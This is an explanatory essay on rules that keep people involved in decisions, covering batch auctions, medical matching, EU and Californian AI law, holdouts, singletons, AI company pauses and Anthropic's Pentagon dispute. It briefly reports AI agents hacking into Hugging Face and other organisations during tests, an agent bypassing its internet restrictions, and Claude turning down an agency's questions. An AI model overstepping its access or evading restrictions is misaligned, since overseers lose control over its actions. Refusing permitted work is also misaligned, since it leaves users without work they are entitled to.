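Some rules remove the reward for speed without limiting how fast people can act. The stock exchange races described earlier, in which firms compete over millionths of a second, have prompted several such designs. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect all the orders that arrived within, say, a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and carry out as many as it could at a single price.

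Suppose someone is offering shares in a fund at $100.00 when news from Chicago makes them worth $100.10. On an ordinary exchange, the first firm to arrive buys them at the old price and gains 10 cents a share. In a batch auction, the seller will probably have withdrawn her offer before the auction runs. If she hasn't, five firms that all want the shares bid the price up to about $100.10, so she gets the 10 cents. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only if the news reaches it too late in the interval between auctions for the others to react, which happens about one time in 10,000.

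A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. Delaying everyone equally doesn't by itself change who trades first, because orders leave the queue in the order they entered it. IEX, an American exchange, sends orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which takes 350 microseconds. During the delay, IEX updates the prices of certain resting orders, so a fast trader can't trade against them at the old price. Other exchanges delay only the traders who want to accept an offer and let those who posted it cancel at once.

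The results have been modest. IEX has been a full exchange since 2016 and handles only a few per cent of American share trading. NYSE American copied its delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later. In Toronto, the Alpha exchange introduced a one-sided delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015. Haoming Chen and colleagues concluded that this raised trading costs in the wider market, because dealers on Alpha could see trades elsewhere and withdraw their offers in time. Researchers from Canada's central bank and market regulator found no evidence that the change had raised costs overall. Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions for regular trading, eventually held every five seconds, until it switched in March 2020 to the continuous trading used by most large markets.

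Most of these experiments left traders free to go to another exchange, so they are a weak test of a rule that covers the whole market. Exchanges also have little reason to do more to reduce the advantage of speed. Budish, Robin Lee and Shim have argued that exchanges earn a lot from selling fast data and space beside their computers, and would lose that income if speed stopped mattering. Like the first hockey player to wear a helmet, an exchange that adopts batch auctions alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

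American hospitals found a similar solution for hiring. In the 1940s they competed for medical students by making offers earlier and earlier. When the medical schools stopped this, hospitals gave students less and less time to answer, and by 1949 a student might have had only a few hours. Since 1952 students and hospitals have ranked each other after months of interviews, and a central office has matched them all on the same day. Almost everybody joined at the start, because hospitals disliked the rush as much as students did.

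This might suit the sisters better than compulsory interviews. If the local trade college let firms make offers to its leavers on only one day in June, the sisters could spend the whole spring meeting candidates without the neighbour's AI hiring the best ones first. The college could easily see whether the neighbour had broken the rule, and she could still let her AI choose.

### Laws that already require a person

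No existing law does quite what the sisters want. The best-known rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including those that select job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, overruling them and stopping them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Military systems are exempt. Two people must normally confirm a match when a system identifies somebody by face or other physical features, but for most other uses the Act does not require a person to approve each decision.

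Nobody has enforced Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it a few days before that date. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready and that firms would have faced much higher costs. The regulation also lets the Commission limit the requirements for some products that other laws already cover equally well, and moves machinery to a separate set of rules.

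A supplier that has sold even one unit of a model before the new date can also go on selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This is similar to hockey's exemption for older players, except that the supplier can sell new copies of an old model. Even when the Act applies in full, the neighbour would not have to interview anyone, though she would need somebody competent to oversee her hiring AI.

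Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, goes further in one respect. Since May 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to step in. So in Europe the neighbour could not normally let her AI reject applicants entirely by itself, but one of her staff could reject them on its advice.

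The EU's highest court narrowed that gap in December 2023. Schufa, Germany's main credit agency, had given a woman a poor score and a lender had refused her a loan. Schufa argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to the organisation that produces a score even when another organisation makes the final decision.

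Enforcement has depended heavily on people willing to sue. Uber drivers took the company to court in the Netherlands after it removed them from its app over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court found that the staff's role was not much more than symbolic. A court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give drivers the information it owed them. Meanwhile, governments have been loosening the rule. Britain, which kept Article 22 when it left the EU, relaxed it in 2025, and in November of that year the European Commission proposed making it easier to rely on the contract exception.

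California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027 (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). It bars employers, including public bodies, from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and if that person can't, they may not use the system's output. They must also tell the employee in writing. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI that flags somebody for chronic absence when the personnel file shows that he was on legally protected leave.

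The law has wide gaps. It does not cover work that a federal statute, regulation or contract requires for defence or aircraft development, to the extent that the work needs the system. A union can waive it in a collective agreement that protects workers from management by algorithm. As National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains, an earlier version would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025. The sisters' neighbour could therefore let an AI choose all her staff and would need to involve a person only when she wanted to dismiss someone. That person may corroborate the AI's decision using the same data the AI used.

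The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs an employer $100 of a manager's time, the penalty alone will deter him only if he expects to be caught more than one time in five. Officials can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law gives employees no direct right to sue and does not define "primarily", which the courts will probably have to do. But once somebody shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that he did not primarily rely on it or that he followed the rules. This helps employees who can't see how the decision was made.

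California had already passed SB 1120, a health insurance law that took effect in January 2025. Under it, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary, and the decision must take account of the patient's own circumstances. Software may still approve treatment by itself. The law binds state-regulated insurers and the contractors who review claims for them. It does not bind employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly, because federal law shields their plans from most state insurance rules. Such plans cover about six in ten US workers who are insured through their jobs.

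Requiring a doctor to make a decision does not guarantee that each case gets much attention. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process was for routine claims. A newer California law, described in PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. The law is too recent for anyone to know how well it works.

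### Four objections

A mandate can make people worse off where the AI decides better. In the two-firm example, both owners prefer the rule only because delegation moves profit from one firm to the other. If delegation also made both firms more efficient, raising each one's profit by $15,000, each would earn $65,000 by delegating and $60,000 under the rule. Customers might also lose if the rule made kitchens more expensive. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an official analysis of the Californian bill, says that automated systems can make decisions far more efficiently and at far greater scale than people. Newsom raised a related concern when he vetoed the 2025 bill. Elletson's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025) reports that he thought its limits on using customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding good workers.

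This is a serious objection, and in medicine it may become decisive. The best reply is to require a person only where that does least harm. SB 1120 does this by letting software approve treatment, so a patient never has to wait for a doctor to confirm an approval. Article 22 lets people agree to an automated decision. A right to ask for a human also seems fairer than a duty to use one every time, because only those who want a human have to accept the delay and the risk of a worse decision. But such a right protects applicants and patients, and does nothing for the sisters, who want to make the decisions themselves.

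Mandates can also protect established firms from competition. Schelling warned that the people who organise such restraint may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly". In 1949 Irving Reingold opened a self-service petrol station in New Jersey and charged about three cents a gallon less than his rivals. The other station owners persuaded the state to ban self-service, officially for safety, and drivers there still aren't allowed to fill their own tanks. Paperwork can have a similar effect because it costs small firms a larger share of their sales. If compliance costs every firm $50,000 a year, that is 0.05% of sales for a firm that sells $100 million but 5% for one that sells $1 million. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that business groups complained about the 2025 bill's cost to smaller firms, and in particular about its treatment of independent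 contractors.

In a 2022 Rutgers University poll, 73% of New Jersey residents said they preferred having somebody fill the tank for them. A rule that began as protection for a few businesses can give the public something it likes, and no station loses customers to a competitor down the road by paying attendants. Legislators can limit the harm from such a rule by exempting very small firms, though each exemption brings back some of the competition the rule was meant to stop. They can also make a mandate expire unless they renew it, so its supporters have to make the case for it again.

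The third objection is that firms will comply only on paper. Overseers often approve what the AI recommends without properly checking it, and a law that requires only a signature won't change that. The Uber case suggests that courts can distinguish real review from nominal review when somebody brings them the evidence. Inspectors could look for that evidence themselves by asking how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they changed the outcome. Still, it would be much harder for inspectors to establish that a reviewer had thought about a case than that she had time to.

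Finally, work may move to places without the rule. The California Chamber of Commerce campaigned in 2025 against what it saw as overregulation of AI, saying it could make the state less competitive. How much work would leave depends on what the rule covers. An employer can't easily avoid Californian law when dismissing workers in California, and a hospital can't move away from its patients. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's AI Act applies to suppliers who sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. But a factory abroad could ship kitchens to Europe without breaking the Act even if AI hired all its workers.

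A government can apply a rule to everything sold in its territory. California bans the sale of pork from pigs bred in very small pens, even if the farm is in Iowa, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023. But proving who chose the joiners in a distant factory would be much harder than inspecting a pen. A common rule on human involvement therefore works well for services that people receive where they live and rather badly for goods, such as kitchens. It works even worse for governments and AI laboratories that answer to no common authority.

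### When a rule removes the penalty

The sisters will stop losing business only if the rule binds nearly everyone who can take their customers. If they sell only to households within an hour's drive, and those households want a local firm to measure the room and fit the units, a regional rule may be enough. If half their customers would be willing to order a kitchen from abroad, the sisters would be like Schelling's whalers, and the rule might hurt every local firm without helping any of them.

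The rule also has to require about as much human involvement as the sisters want to keep. If AI is a hundred times as fast as people and the sisters reserve 5% of the work for people, their neighbour, who reserves none, is about six times as fast as they are. A rule requiring 1% would still leave her three times as fast, so the sisters would keep losing a good deal of business. Only a 5% rule would close the gap, and many other owners would find that excessive.

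Both firms also have to expect that cheating won't give an advantage, which favours rules about things outsiders can see. A college can check the date of a job offer, and a recruit knows whether she met the owner, but nobody can check whether the owner listened to her. If the neighbour had to hold interviews, she could sit through them and then hire whoever her AI had picked. The sisters might not mind, because she would have spent as much time as they did and interviewing would no longer put them at a disadvantage.

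A common rule could hardly cover the sisters' loyalty to their father's supplier. A law could require fair notice before a firm drops a supplier, but it could not reasonably require every cabinet maker to keep one who charges too much because he was once kind to the owner's father, so the sisters will have to pay the extra cost themselves.

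## Rivals who refuse the common rule

Suppose a region's cabinet makers agree to make job offers to college leavers on a single day in June, but one firm ignores the agreement and its AI signs up the best leavers in March. That firm is a holdout, a competitor that rejects or breaks a common rule.

In his 2019 post, Christiano conceded that strong scruples probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority suppresses the unscrupulous. He also noted that a majority can stop a minority without copying it. The other 99 firms, for example, can ask the college to keep the hundredth out instead of learning to poach apprentices better than it does.

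A holdout is cheap to stop while it is small. Suppose making it comply costs the others half as much as it owns, in inspectors, lawyers and lost trade. If the holdout has a share s of all resources, each of the others must give up a fraction 0.5 × s/(1 − s) of its own.

| Holdout's share | What each of the others gives up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |

If a holdout's annual growth rate is 20 percentage points higher than that of the other firms, its share rises from 1% to 10% in about twelve years, and acting against it then costs each of them eleven times as much. But at 1% it does little harm, and every firm would rather leave the expense to someone else. That is one reason to want a standing authority whose job is to act early.

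### A single authority

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the most complete version. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. It could even be a moral code whose followers favour one another. Once enough people follow such a code and can recognise one another, outsiders gain by joining. Cabinet makers could try a small version by passing their surplus orders only to firms that keep the June rule.

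Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. It could also change what makes a population grow, and so address a danger he described elsewhere, that beings who spend nothing on art or friendship outgrow those who do. For the sisters, that change might be a tax on full delegation high enough to cancel its advantage.

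Bostrom also explains why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. When a state stagnates, others overtake it, its people emigrate, and reformers can cite better-run countries as examples. Some three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Under a bad world authority, there would be no other countries to compete with it, take in its emigrants or serve as examples, and improved surveillance might let it last indefinitely. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this risk by preserving different societies within it. He also warns that trying to create a singleton by force while others still have significant power could be costly and dangerous.

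In 2005 Nick Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to nation states and international bodies. That trend is less clear than it looks, since United Nations membership has grown from 51 states to 193.

### Rivals who cannot be bought off

Carlsmith takes such control seriously because some possible rivals would never bargain. Most competitors want resources to use them. Even an AI that cared only about making paperclips, a stock example in AI safety, would agree not to waste fuel in a race for the galaxies, because wasted fuel means fewer paperclips. Shulman's Locusts, by contrast, want the expansion itself. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and they would refuse an arms treaty because they like building weapons.

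Dealing with them would mean forbidding anyone to create such beings, or limiting space settlement, population growth, technology and armies for everyone. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. The comparison fits because the table suggests that an authority does best to act while a rival is still small, when it has the least evidence that the rival is dangerous.

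An authority in that position could easily suppress harmless people. If it judged groups by growth alone, its first target would be the Amish. Carlsmith ends his talk by reading Louise Glück's poem "Witchgrass", in which a weed tells the gardener that it is not the enemy and that the flowers were dying anyway.

He also worries that people who need power to enforce a rule may come to want power for its own sake, so the authority could turn into the thing it was meant to prevent. He wonders whether a world of Locusts would be as empty as people assume, since its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and might be conscious and quite varied. He does not think this is a good enough reason to risk such a world.

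Human holdouts, unlike Locusts, can usually be bargained with. The firm that hires in March might wait until June if the college guaranteed it a fair share of the good joiners. The sisters' neighbour wants money, presumably to spend. Treating such people as if they could not be bargained with is wasteful and, where they have weapons, dangerous. The hard cases are more likely to be governments and companies that would accept a limit but don't believe the others will keep it.

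### AI companies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This made its restraint depend on rivals that refuse the common rule.

Companies paused some training on their own that summer anyway, after their systems alarmed them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, suspended its higher-risk training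 for several weeks.

Industry employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a call for restraint. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the pace should be controlled and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

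Embedded evaluators do not slow anybody down, which is probably why two rivals could accept them within days. They would become useful later, when they could tell outsiders whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. The second step, setting a pace together, is harder. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, so the companies would probably need the government's permission.

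The government showed little interest in slowing down. In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On the 29th he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors that no court can enforce. A few days earlier the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. These steps could help with a crisis, but they do not limit development.

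Meanwhile the companies went on competing. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved a release planned for October, and Google announced its new leading model two days later.

The cost of the pauses is hard to establish because companies do not publish what a delayed model would have earned. OpenAI lost training time and whatever revenue the shelved model would have brought in, and customers who wanted that model had to wait or buy from someone else. The pauses do not seem to have frightened its investors. On 29 September Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, though most of that rise must reflect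 growth before the pauses.

The effect of lost training time can be estimated very roughly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the doubling time for the length of task an AI can complete at about four months. If that continues, a company that stops training completely while its rivals continue will fall behind by about 8% after two weeks, by a factor of 2.8 after six months and by a factor of eight after a year. OpenAI's first pause covered only some of its training, so even 8% is probably too high. A two-week loss also happens only once, unless the missing models would have helped to build the next ones. So far the companies have tried only short pauses that set them back little, which is weak evidence about whether any of them could withstand a long one.

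### Weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and does not provide for inspections. Agreeing was easy because neither country had much to gain by breaking it. Both have nuclear missiles on submarines, which an enemy would struggle to find, so a president who takes an hour to think can still retaliate.

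In the 1980s the Soviet Union delegated part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a system called Perimeter, which was designed to retaliate if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. Perimeter's designers argued that leaders who were sure of retaliation would feel less pressure to fire quickly on an uncertain warning.

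Governments have found it much harder to agree about ordinary weapons, because autonomy brings an advantage in battle. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a treaty because decisions need consensus. In 2023 they gave their group of experts until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for further work towards an agreement, with the United States and Russia voting against.

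The 156 governments could write a treaty without them, as others did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, but most of the world kept to it for more than two decades. Then Russia, which had gone on using mines, invaded Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. Countries without such a neighbour had little reason to follow them. A treaty can last in most of the world without a powerful country and still lose the members that country threatens.

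### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also refuse a customer's terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US defence department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of what followed. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to add an "any lawful use" term to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

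On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The government normally reserves this label for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and the label can stop other defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Hegseth's department then ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued over both. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation made under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. She also found that the government had punished the company for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers risks from "any person", so the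 majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

The department's case had some force. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Officials feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. But the department could have just bought a different tool, whereas the label affects other companies' business. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.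 The court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The case is not over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

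Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has assessed that figure. The company raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, so the loss has not ruined it. A small contractor that depended on defence work would have had to give in or close.

The department seems to have lost something too. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes a CNBC report that the department used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC that it no longer used Claude for "war activities". He said that Anthropic had also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This goes well beyond the two prohibitions the court described.

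Anthropic was in the position of George, the chemist who would not make weapons. Its refusal keeps Claude out of some uses, but the department can still buy another company's model for the same purpose, and the "any lawful use" term ensures that the department's suppliers will not object. Here the authority with the power to exclude suppliers used it against the one that had shown restraint. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also suggests that the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose limits conflict with its needs. So anyone who wants a strong authority to enforce human involvement should consider what it would do under a leader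 who wanted the opposite.

### What makes a holdout manageable

A rule is much more likely to succeed if its supporters can detect breaches. Seismographs pick up all but the smallest underground nuclear explosions worldwide, so a government can hardly test a bomb of useful size in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Breaches of a rule on autonomous weapons would also be hard to detect, because a drone that needs a pilot's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. Satellites can find the buildings where leading AI models are trained, which use as much electricity as a city. But inspectors would have to go inside to learn whether the computers were training a new model or serving customers,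 and whether people were still making the decisions.

Detection achieves little unless the others can then shut the holdout out of something it needs. Suppose a firm gains G by breaking a rule, loses that gain if the others catch it, and also loses L in penalties. Breaking the rule pays only while the chance of being caught is below

G / (G + L).

If hiring in March is worth $5,000 a year to the cabinet firm, and losing access to the college would cost it $15,000, the firm should comply once it expects to be caught more than one time in four. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, applied the same principle by banning members from trading in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Staying out meant losing markets, and eventually every UN member joined.

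Advanced chips offer a similar opportunity. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the United States has restricted China's access to leading AI chips since 2022. Chinese companies have still produced strong models, partly by using their chips more efficiently, and the restrictions have given China a reason to build its own chip industry. Chips are also harder to keep from a small firm than from a country. Several companies publish capable models that anyone can download, so cutting off a small firm's supply would not stop it from letting AI choose its staff.

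The size of the lead matters because it takes time to detect a holdout and exclude it. Suppose AI companies agreed to stop training larger models, inspectors needed six months to notice a breach, and governments took another six to agree on a response. At Anthropic's estimated doubling rate, the holdout's models could by then handle tasks eight times as long as everybody else's, and the holdout might be strong enough to ignore the response. If the others had slowed to half speed instead of stopping, its models would handle tasks only about 2.8 times as long. The others would also still have working laboratories and could speed up again if the holdout refused to stop. So a group that expects a holdout may be safer with a modest limit it can keep for years than with a full stop it would have to abandon in a panic.

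The June hiring day does well by all these standards because breaches are easy to see, the college can turn a firm away, and a holdout gains only a few good apprentices before the others act. A rule against letting AI choose staff would do much worse. The sisters could not see inside their neighbour's office, and even if they proved that her AI had made the choice, they would need someone with the power to punish her.
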